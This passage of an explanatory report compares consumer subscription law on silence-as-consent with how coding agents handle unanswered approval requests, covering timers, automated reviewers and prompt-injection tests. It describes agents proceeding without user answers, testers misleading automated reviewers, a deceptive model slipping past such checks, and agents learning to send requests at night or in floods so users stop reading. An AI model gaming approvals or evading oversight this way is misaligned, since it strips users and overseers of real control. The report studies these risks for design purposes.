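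Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in April 2021, in a case that consumer groups brought against Postbank. The bank's terms let it propose a change to the contract and treat a customer's silence as agreement. Postbank had to give two months' notice and explain the effect of silence, and the customer could object or leave without charge.

The court struck down the terms despite these safeguards because they put no real limit on what the bank could change. Postbank could have treated a customer's silence as consent to changes in the basic terms of the contract, including its fees, and the court held that changes that large need an actual agreement. A clause limited to minor changes might be valid. In November 2024, the same court ruled against a savings bank that had raised its fees under a similar clause. It found that a customer had not agreed to the higher fees by continuing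 to use his account for years.

### The American cancellation rule

The United States relies more on disclosure. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) lets online sellers use negative options if they disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Once the customer has expressly agreed to the contract, the seller can treat silence as consent to renew it.

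ROSCA covers only internet sales. The FTC's own 1973 rule covers only prenotification plans for goods, and by 2024 FTC staff estimated that just 25 sellers were subject to it. In October 2024 the FTC broadened the rule to cover every kind of negative option and required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up.

On 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply in full, a federal appeals court vacated the new rule because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The law requires that analysis for rules with an economic impact above $100 million. The court did not decide whether the rule was a good one.

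The FTC began a new rulemaking on negative options in March 2026 by asking for public comments. It could next propose a rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). The FTC says complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 in 2025. Some of that increase may reflect the growing number of subscriptions.

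Visa has required sellers since 2020 to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a trial. New York City's rule that subscriptions must be as easy to cancel as to start was set to take effect on 1 October 2026, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

### Amazon and later cases

The FTC kept enforcing ROSCA after losing the broader rule. It had sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company signed people up for Prime without their consent and made cancelling difficult. On 17 September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had violated parts of ROSCA. Eight days later, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easier way to cancel.

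Under the settlement, customers received an automatic refund if they had joined Prime through certain screens and used no more than three of its benefits in a twelve-month period. Low use is a reasonable sign that someone did not want the membership, which is consistent with the unread subscriptions in the newspaper experiment. But the test is imperfect because a person can use free delivery often without realising that they are paying for it.

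In January 2026 the FTC sued JustAnswer, a website that connects people with experts. The agency alleged that the company advertised access for $1 to $5 but charged monthly fees of up to $125, which it disclosed in smaller type near the payment button. On 2 October the FTC and two states sued a contact lens retailer, partly over how it explained cancelling automatic refills, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026).

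### Reminders in the United Kingdom

The British government plans to bring new subscription rules into force in January 2027. It estimates that people in the UK have 155 million active subscriptions and spend £1.6 billion a year on ones they don't want (Mann, 2026, *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’*). At the government's average of £14 a month, that would be about 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6% of the total. This supports the sellers' argument that most customers want what they pay for, although people may not report subscriptions they have forgotten.

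Sellers will have to remind customers about renewal payments every six months, and send an extra, earlier reminder before a contract renews for a year or more, according to Subscription Compass' *Subscription renewal reminder rules in the UK*. Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a trial becomes a paid plan or a long contract renews. *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), the draft that sets out the cancellation details, still needs Parliament's approval.

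The British reminders will come as often as the choices that Einav and colleagues modelled, but will probably have a smaller effect, because a British customer who ignores one will keep paying. In the model, a subscription ended unless the customer chose to continue. Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* explains that the draft rules exclude utilities, telecoms and financial services, and apply only to contracts made from January 2027. People who have already forgotten a subscription will therefore get no new reminder about it.

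## What deployed AI agents do when nobody answers

A British subscriber will have 14 days to cancel after a trial turns into a paid plan, but the user of an AI agent may have less than a minute to object. If the user doesn't answer, what the agent does next depends largely on the kind of request it sent.

An agent may ask a user to approve a plan, answer a question or permit one action, and a single task can involve all three. For example, GitHub (2026) added a plan mode to the command-line version of its Copilot agent. In this mode, the agent asks about scope and design and drafts a plan before it writes any code.

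The table shows how five coding agents have handled unanswered requests: Devin, Google's Jules, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

| Request | Agent | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Devin | Starts after 30 seconds by default |
| Plan | Jules | Starts when a timer ends, if the user has left |
| Plan | Claude Code | Waits |
| Question | Claude Code, first days of July 2026 | Continues after 60 seconds |
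| Question | Claude Code since version 2.1.200 | Waits, unless the user has set a timer |
| Question | Codex in plan mode, July 2026 | May pick an answer after 60 seconds |
| Question | Cursor since version 3.10 | Waits |
| Permission to switch to plan mode | Cursor | Counts as refused after 15 seconds |
| Permission for one action | Claude Code with manual approval | Waits |

### Plans that start on a timer

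Unlike Devin's timer, which runs whether or not the user is at the screen, Jules's timer is for users who leave. Jules lists its planned steps and assumptions beside an approval button. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that if the user navigates away, Jules will eventually approve the plan itself, "so there is no need to babysit." Google does not say how long that takes. Jules works on a copy of the code in a virtual machine, which limits the damage an unwanted plan can do.

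Since January 2026, a second agent called the Planning Critic has reviewed and revised the plans that go ahead without a person's approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. The announcement doesn't give the rates or define failure. If the reduction is relative and 20 in 100 tasks failed before, about 18 would fail now.

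A second model can detect that a step will not work, but it cannot find out that the user meant a different page of the website. Users seem to object to plans often. Plans in Claude Code wait for an answer, and users reject 39% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If users of Devin and Jules objected at the same rate, they would have rejected about two in five of the plans that a timer starts. The share could be much lower, because people may ask for a plan mainly when a task is difficult, and some rejections probably request only a small change.

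### The sixty-second timer in Claude Code

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool asks the user a multiple-choice question in the middle of a task. It used to wait indefinitely for an answer. Starting with version 2.1.198, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates to 1 July, the tool waited 60 seconds and then sent the model a message saying that the user might be away from the keyboard and that the model should proceed on its best judgement.

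nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises what the developer Olaf Alders found by comparing the program's code before and after the change. The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the question looked like any other. If someone answered part of a longer question and then stepped away, the timer submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest. None of the 30 entries in that version's release notes was about the timer.

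Users found out about the timer when their agents proceeded without an answer. Aleksey Nogin reported it on 2 July on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. His report drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments, and within an hour someone had found an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. Another user later described looking up the answer in product documentation on a second monitor while the agent went ahead on the assumption that he might be away.

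Anthropic reversed the default about two days after Nogin's report. According to the release notes, from version 2.1.200 questions wait for an answer unless users turn on a timer in the settings. The options are one minute, five minutes, ten minutes or never. Some people still encountered the old behaviour after the fix, including the blogger, whose agent answered for him three times on 9 July, several days later, perhaps because he was still running an older version.

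According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), a timeout under the new setting submits the options the user has already selected, if any, and ignores the option the agent marked as recommended. A choice the user was still considering can therefore become the answer. In *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Tsukuboshi (2026) advises a longer timer for long automated jobs and no timer where important decisions are likely.

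According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads the timer from the user's own settings and ignores it in settings files that a team shares with its code, so a colleague cannot turn it on for everyone on a project.

Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool, wrote in an online discussion that the timer was his change, and apologised for how he had introduced it. Users had told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and his colleagues had liked the timer. He said it should have been optional from the start and listed in the release notes. He also said he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", although some users had come to rely on it as one.

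Alders found that the timer applied only to AskUserQuestion, not to plan approvals or permission prompts for tool use. The nocode.tech headline about Claude Code approving actions is therefore misleading, and the site has an interest in the matter because it promotes other ways of building software. But the exemption didn't protect people who had turned permission prompts off. If their agent asked whether to deploy to the test server or the live one, that question was their last chance to step in.

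Several people who disliked how Anthropic introduced the timer agreed that it addressed a real problem. They had left an agent with hours of work and come back to find that it had stopped at a question within minutes. One commenter blamed the breadth of the tool, which the agent uses to get authorisation, ask for missing information and learn the user's preferences, and argued that these uses should not share one timeout. An agent can use a harmless default for a button's colour, but it has no default for a missing account number.

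### Codex and a deadline set by the agent

Codex has a similar timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) traces it to an optional field in the question. Mercer is a pen name used by staff at Aident, a company that connects agents to other software. When the model asks a question, it can include a time limit, after which the program may settle the question. The agent writes both the question and the deadline, much as the uncle in *Felthouse v Bindley* wrote both the offer and the rule for accepting it.

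A request for a setting to turn this off was still open on 31 July 2026. Mercer suggests two workarounds. Users can instruct the model to leave out the time limit, though some have reported that it still appears. They can also install a short script that deletes the limit before the question reaches the screen, which does not depend on the model following an instruction.

OpenAI then began testing a different approach, which Vaughan (2026) describes in *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154*. In test versions from early September, the agent adds each question to a list on the user's screen and keeps working. The user can answer the question, skip it or leave it for later. A new question still shows a countdown, which disappears once the user opens the question or starts typing.

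This keeps the agent busy without forcing the user to hurry, but by the time a late answer arrives, the agent may have already built something on the opposite assumption. In the model by Wang, Liu and Wang described earlier, the agent works only on what does not depend on the answer. Vaughan mentions no such limit in Codex. If an agent asks whether a renamed function must keep working under its old name, and then goes on renaming, it could have a lot to undo.

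### Cursor and answers that nobody gave

In Cursor, the fault lay in the program, which sent the agent false notices that the user had skipped a question. The user who filed *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* had left questions open overnight and found that the agent had received a skip notice after about 44 seconds. The user then ran eight timed tests without answering any questions. All eight produced a false skip, after between 18 minutes and more than three hours. The same type of question lasted 18 minutes in one round and 2 hours 20 minutes in the next, so users could not have learned how long they had to answer.

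In at least one case, the false skip arrived while the user was typing an answer, and the agent never received it. Another user woke a sleeping computer and found that the agent had changed files while the questions were still on the screen.

Cursor's staff traced the fault to dropped connections. When a connection closed after a long idle period, the program had no answer to pass on, so it sent the skip message. An agent that had asked whether to delete some files would then read that the user had chosen to let it decide.

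A user in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* reported that a first repair, in June, did not fully work. Since version 3.10, a question has stayed open when the connection drops. The user had asked for separate messages for a timeout and a skip, but Cursor decided they were no longer needed because only a person could now skip a question. An agent that waits can appear frozen, however. In *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, someone reported in August that Cursor had frozen, and staff explained that an agent pauses until the user answers or skips its question.

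The fix did not cover requests to change mode. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user running a later version, 3.14.7, recounts asking for a plan, turning to another task, and returning to read that they had rejected plan mode. Staff replied that these requests expire after 15 seconds. If Cursor is in the background when one expires, the agent gets a message that the user refused.

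This is a deny-on-timeout rule, which would be the cautious choice in most settings. Here the agent was asking to slow down and plan, so the refusal removed a safeguard the user had expressly requested. Staff suggested either selecting plan mode before sending the instruction or approving every mode change in advance, though the second option would also approve a switch out of plan mode.

### Permission for one action

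Like most of the harnesses Joshi tested, Claude Code puts no timer on permission prompts when the user approves actions by hand. In OpenAI's Codex, a call to an outside app always needs approval if the call is labeled as destructive.

There is little published advice on timeouts, but it mostly favours stopping, as do the designs by Joshi and others described earlier. Mercer advises users to tell Codex that silence is never approval for deletions, purchases, outside messages or permission changes, and to let it choose the narrowest option if nobody answers only in read-only research. In practice, agents wait for an answer more often than they refuse the action on a timeout.

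A software fault can also lead to an unanswered prompt being approved. Until a fix in June 2026, Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if someone had typed them. According to the note on the fix, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.183*, such messages can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most permission prompts. Before the fix, an automatic message that arrived while an action was pending could apparently have approved it.

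An agent can also avoid the wait by asking less. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco describes a passage he found in the instructions that Anthropic gives the model in Claude Code. It says the user "is not watching in real time" and cannot answer questions, and it tells the model to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and stop only for destructive ones or a real change in scope. But Milco was watching, and had set Claude Code to ask before acting. The passage appears only in some sessions, and he could not tell what determines which ones.

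Such an instruction is written on the assumption that nobody will answer, whereas a timer at least gives the user some seconds to object. It probably doesn't affect permission prompts, because the harness sends those regardless of what the model has read. But it can stop the agent from asking the questions from which a user would have learned what it was about to do.

### How much an express answer adds

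Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if their answer is informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the commands were bad. The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it suggests that many of the same people object when they have something worth reading.

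Anthropic paid a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's response. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's automated check, a classifier model that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published figures are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

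| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked.

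Fatigue seems to explain part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Approval from a tired reviewer is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that reviewers approve 98% of the safe ones. If they approve dangerous commands as often as these testers did, Bayes' rule gives an approved command a 0.88% chance of being dangerous, rising to 0.97% after 50 prompts. A command allowed through on silence would have a 1% chance. With the classifier's results and the same 98% for safe commands, an approved command has a 0.11% chance.

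The 98% is an assumption. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in this test, which matters because a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The nearest evidence comes from Gusto, a payroll company, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were right.

The testers also had little reason to care, because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Developers might read more closely when about to wipe a customer database, or less closely when facing a deadline. Anthropic paid for the study, designed the classifier and published the comparison while making auto mode the default, so it would be valuable for an independent group to repeat the study with people's own projects. Even so, modest changes in design would not close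 the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users who do see a prompt can answer it by accident. In the discussion where Shihipar apologised, several users complained that clicking only to bring the window forward had selected an option, and one said that the click had counted as approval.

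### Automated review in place of a person

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. OpenAI had released a similar feature, Auto-review, for Codex in April. Both features resemble the English planning appeal, in which an unanswered application goes to another decision-maker. With these features, however, the request goes straight to the substitute decision-maker, and the person usually never sees it.

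In Codex, the agent can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, but needs approval to reach outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but a second model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

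The automated reviewer therefore approved 99% of the requests it saw, a higher share than the 97% approved by Claude Code's users, which looks like reflexive clicking. The requests differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they show why a high approval rate is a poor measure of a review's quality. Measuring quality requires a test with known bad actions. On artificial cases, OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overreached, for example by weakening a security setting or deleting data irreversibly.

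It caught 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection attack, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read. The rate falls to 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data are included, though OpenAI's researchers thought many of the additional misses were too minor to block.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. "Serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions.

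Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses in the classifier when it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it again with others Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says these attacks are more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

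In a second outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This test is weaker evidence about the classifier than the first, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted almost all of the attacks. The figures for Codex are better evidence that a check helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% under Auto-review.

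Neither company treats the check as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. An automated reviewer can also misunderstand what the user wants in the same way as the agent, because both read the same instructions. It can recognise a leaked password more easily than a feature that nobody asked for.

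Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches the company's production infrastructure and checks each step by hand. He reads far fewer prompts than someone who approves everything manually, and the study suggests that the first few prompts of a session get the most attention.

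Claude Code also leaves auto mode and returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The approval prompts have no timer, so if the user has gone home, the agent waits.

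## Which agent actions could proceed without an answer

A developer who leaves a coding agent running overnight may find several unanswered requests for approval in the morning. The software can refuse such a request, go ahead if the user listed the action beforehand, pass the request to another reviewer, or leave it open while the agent does something else. A product can use a different approach for each kind of action.

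### Refusing when nobody answers

The strictest view is that silence never authorises anything. Microsoft's *Chapter 5*, part of a tutorial on writing rules for agents, comes close to this view. In its example, an agent tries to transfer $5,000 to a supplier. The software requests a manager's approval and refuses the transfer if nobody answers within 300 seconds. The software also has a setting that approves on timeout, but Microsoft expects people to use it rarely, because an unimportant action would not have needed a person's approval.

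This is a good argument. The agent has to ask because somebody decided that its judgement was not enough, and its judgement is no better after five minutes without an answer. A mistaken refusal is also usually easy to correct, since the user can approve the same transfer in the morning.

But refusing doesn't always leave things as they were. If an agent isn't allowed to renew a website's security certificate, the certificate expires and visitors get a warning instead of the site. The rule also protects only against actions that somebody listed. Under Microsoft's sample policy, the software allows any action that matches no rule, so an agent can write files without asking anyone. A team that gets tired of overnight refusals may remove the approval requirement, and then nobody gets a chance to object.

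### Going ahead with actions listed in advance

Before leaving, a user can tell an agent which reversible actions it may take if the user doesn't reply. An agent that then refuses to take them is ignoring the user's instruction.

No organisation seems to hold exactly this position, but some let agents take a limited set of actions without requesting approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help scientists run large computations. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to its own configuration could widen its permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation.

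*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends limiting each such permission to a specific command, type of parameter or resource, keeping a record of it, and making it easy to revoke. Riskier operations should be ineligible or need regular reconfirmation. Joshi adds that the software should show what a permission covers before saving it, and should store it where the model cannot write.

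If the user has already listed an action, the agent often shouldn't send a request at all. But a short wait lets a user who is still at the desk choose, and some requests ask about preferences the user could not have settled before seeing the options.

The greater risk is that the list covers more than the user realised. As AWS points out, a standing permission moves human judgement to the moment the user grants it. A developer who allows "edits to the project" may not remember that one of the project's files controls what gets deployed.

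### Passing the request to someone else

AWS treats an approval process without a timeout or a backup reviewer as a design mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. When time runs out, the software can notify a second reviewer or a manager, or default to a safe option, usually blocking the action. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* sends a reminder after four hours and escalates the request to a manager after 24.

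*AutoSwarm* (2026), a design for teams of agents, sends an expired question to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original objective and the available evidence. The question stays unresolved until then, and the system does not mark a missing result as accepted. Before an agent starts waiting, the system checks that the respondent can answer without needing that agent's work, because two agents waiting for each other would never finish.

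Unlike the others, this approach can produce a real decision at three in the morning. It needs a second reviewer with the authority and information to decide, and a developer working alone may not have one. A manager woken by a phone may also approve just to get back to sleep.

An automated reviewer is always available. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use its automated review submit about 25% more code changes, but they chose that mode themselves, so the review may not have caused the increase, and more changes are not necessarily better ones. An automated reviewer also cannot infer an unstated preference. AWS warns against relying on a language model to judge a request's risk if the model has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker's text could lead it to classify the request as harmless.

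### Leaving the request open

If the agent has other work, it can leave the decision to the user and keep working overnight. Wang and colleagues use the example of an agent that is comparing suppliers and does not know the longest acceptable delivery time. If it still has costs to calculate, it should often ask the manager at once and do the calculations while it waits. If it has nothing else to do, it may do better to search earlier orders before asking the manager.

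In one example, the manager is available half the time and there is a 50% chance that earlier orders contain the answer. Giving the agent one more piece of independent work raises its chance of getting an answer from the manager from 50% to 75%. A well-designed agent may therefore ask more often, so the number of questions is a poor measure of its quality. The model assumes that the agent can recognise what work does not depend on the answer, which is harder in a large program than in a list of suppliers.

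A request can also become outdated while it waits. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the blocked action, so a late approval applies to what the user saw. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design for a control program that keeps a verifiable record of an agent's actions. The program checks the agent's permissions again before carrying out a late approval, because they may have changed. Neither step would detect other changes, such as a colleague having already paid the invoice.

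Cloudflare's system can hold a request for months. A user who hasn't answered by then has in effect refused it, and work that depends on it may be worthless.

### What research on deference assumes about silence

Some research on how agents should defer to people treats silence as permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce an action and wait. If the robot waits and the person does not switch it off, it goes ahead.

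"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the person stops every harmful action and allows every good one, a robot whose goal is the person's benefit never does worse by announcing an action first. If the person's choice is unrelated to whether the action is good, announcing is never better than the better of the other two options, which are acting without announcing and not acting. A sleeping user is an example because she lets every action through.

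Suppose an action has a 90% chance of benefiting the user by 10 and a 10% chance of harming her by 50. Acting without asking is worth 4 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). Announcing the action to an attentive user is worth 9, because she stops the harmful cases. Announcing it to a sleeping user and then going ahead is worth 4, the same as acting without asking.

The table compares the four ways of handling her silence and repeats the calculation for a mistake that causes a loss of 200. The hypothetical second reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions and approves all good ones.

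| What follows the silence | Average value if a mistake costs 50 | Average value if a mistake costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes ahead | 4 | −11 |
| The software refuses | 0 | 0 |
| A second reviewer decides | 8 | 5 |
| The request waits for the user | 9 minus the cost of waiting | 9 minus the cost of waiting |

Going ahead is better than refusing only when a mistake would do little harm. Waiting is better than both if the delay would do little harm.

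In Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the person trusts, the proposed action goes ahead. They reason that people cannot monitor every decision, so a person implicitly chooses whether to oversee. This treats a sleeping person the same as one who trusts the agent. In their simulation, the system became safe because the agent learned to ask near danger and the simulated person learned to step in there, which a sleeping user cannot do.

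Experiments with people suggest that silence means different things to different users. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to mark moves in the video game Pac-Man as correct or bad. On average, they said nothing about 30% of the moves. A learning program did better when it treated their silence as approval, even for volunteers who had been told that silence would count as criticism. But most of the moves were better than random ones, so marking every move as good also beat marking every move as bad.

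Telling people how their silence will be interpreted can change how they respond, sometimes for the worse. When Cederborg and colleagues told half of the volunteers that silence would mean "no mistake", their feedback became less useful, and the program's average score on one board fell from 413 to 371. With no feedback at all, the average was 354.

The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports that some trainers mostly reward good actions, some mostly punish bad ones, and others do nothing. Silence would mean disapproval from the first group, approval from the second, and nothing from the third. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that learns from its users' reactions. The latest version takes the cautious approach of having the model learn nothing from silence.

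### Official guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives the clearest official advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because supervisors are unreachable. It also recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments and sending messages.

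IMDA's framework lets users and organisations relax the rules beforehand. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. A team can loosen this for low-risk projects such as an internal documentation site. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask again. IMDA therefore accepts permission given in advance, but does not suggest that an agent can treat a timeout as permission.

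Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them, but it has no general rule for unanswered requests. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so silence cannot count as confirmation. There are exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the Act leaves most decisions about proceeding without an answer to the agent's developers and users.

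### Six conditions for going ahead

The rules on silence in other fields suggest a test with six conditions, all of which must hold before an agent may proceed without an answer. No court or legislature has adopted this test, and the precedents dealt with other problems, but each condition addresses something that went wrong in another field or that lawmakers tried to prevent.

| Condition | Where it comes from |
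|---|---|
| The user set the rule, not the agent | *Felthouse v Bindley*, where the person asking could not decide what silence meant, and *Selectmove*, where the person answering perhaps could |
| The request arrived and was complete | The EU's Services Directive, which starts the clock only when the file is complete, and the law of ratification, which requires knowledge of the material facts |
| The user could have objected in time | The 72-hour periods at the UN and Apache, and the British MPs who objected but could not get a vote |
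| The action affects no third party or excluded interest | The EU Court of Justice's rulings on environmental permits, and Italy's list of excluded fields |
| The user can undo the action after a late objection | Apache projects that make routine changes first and reverse them if someone complains |
| The record says "no answer", not "approved" | Cursor's false reports that users had skipped a question, and Italy's certificates, which state that the deadline passed |

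The user's rule also has to be specific. "Do whatever seems best" is too broad, which is the same defect that made Postbank's silence clause invalid.

The third condition is hard to meet at night. An agent that asks at 2 a.m. and acts at 2:10 gives a sleeping user no chance to object beforehand. If nothing depends on the change until she wakes up, she can object just as effectively at 8 a.m. But if the action will be hard to undo by morning, she needs a chance to object before the agent acts.

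A log can record timeouts accurately only if it has a way to store them. Cloudflare's sample approval log accepts only "approved" or "rejected", and each entry must name whoever decided. An engineer who copied it would have to leave timeouts out or record a decision that nobody made. Joshi recommends that every refusal state its source, such as the user, a rule or nobody being there, because a model that receives only "denied" may try to get around the refusal. He also describes a program that answers an open request with "cancel" as it shuts down, which makes the shutdown look like a refusal by the user.

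The test is strict, and few consequential actions will pass it. This does limited harm, because the agent can still hand a request that fails the test to someone else or leave it open.

### One night's requests

Suppose a developer who maintains an online shop stops work at 11 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m., with a colleague on call for emergencies. Before leaving, she writes that if she does not answer within ten minutes, her AI agent may choose names, edit code on a separate branch (a copy that customers do not use), and renew existing security certificates with the same supplier. One certificate expires at 3 a.m.

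| Request | Does it pass? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Name a variable | Yes | Picks a name and lists it for the morning |
| Edit a separate branch | Yes | Makes the edits in small, reversible steps |
| Renew the certificate | Yes, because she listed it | Renews it on the same terms |
| Email a customer | No, because it affects a third party and she cannot recall it | Saves a draft |
| Merge code into production | No, because customers start using it at once | Prepares the merge and tests it |
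| Delete a backup | No, because she cannot undo it | Keeps the backup |

Even in the easy cases, whether an agent can proceed without an answer depends on the details. Renaming a variable matters little if only one program uses it, but it affects third parties if other companies' software refers to that name. Editing a branch is harmless only if the changes stay there, and some projects automatically publish a preview of every change.

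The certificate is the hardest case. Renewing it affects everyone who visits the shop, so under a strict reading of the third-party condition, the agent would send the request to the colleague on call. But the visitors, like the developer, want a working site, and a renewal on the same terms changes nothing else for them. If she had not listed renewals, the agent would have to rely on something like agency of necessity, which would not apply as long as it could reach the colleague.

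The merge may not be fully reversible. Restoring the old code takes minutes, but that would not repair any orders the new code had saved incorrectly overnight.

The developer could also compare costs. Going ahead is cheaper than waiting if

p × U < W

where p is the probability that she would object, U is the cost of undoing the action, and W is the cost of waiting until morning. Because she is asleep, her silence does not change p. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which can serve as rough low and high values. The costs are invented.

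| | Renew the certificate | Merge into production |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of undoing (U) | $50 to replace it again | $6,000 to repair a night's orders |
| p × U at 3% | $1.50 | $180 |
| p × U at 39% | $19.50 | $2,340 |
| Cost of waiting (W) | $1,500 for five hours offline | $150 for colleagues delayed in the morning |

Going ahead with the certificate has a much lower expected loss than waiting at either value of p. The merge should wait at both values, though 3% is only slightly above the break-even point of 2.5%. The real value of p is probably higher than 3%, because some users approve prompts out of habit.

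The calculation cannot replace the test because it counts only the developer's losses. If p were 2%, it would favour merging, but a mistake would also harm customers whose orders went missing, and they never agreed to the rule.

### An agent that gains from silence

An agent that is rewarded for finishing tasks benefits from silence if it may proceed when nobody answers. If requests sent at 2 a.m. go through more often than those sent at 2 p.m., training can favour sending them at 2 a.m., even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone. Training can also favour vague requests that hide the objectionable part, or so many requests that the user stops reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

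Nobody seems to have documented a deployed agent learning to exploit deadlines this way. But human applicants do something similar, and in Codex the model could write both the question and its time limit.

In the off-switch model, a robot whose only goal is a good outcome for the user has no reason to wait until she is asleep to ask. In the example above, an attentive user's answer raises the value of asking from 4 to 9. But this depends on the agent having that goal. An agent that earns the same reward for any finished task gains nothing from her objections.

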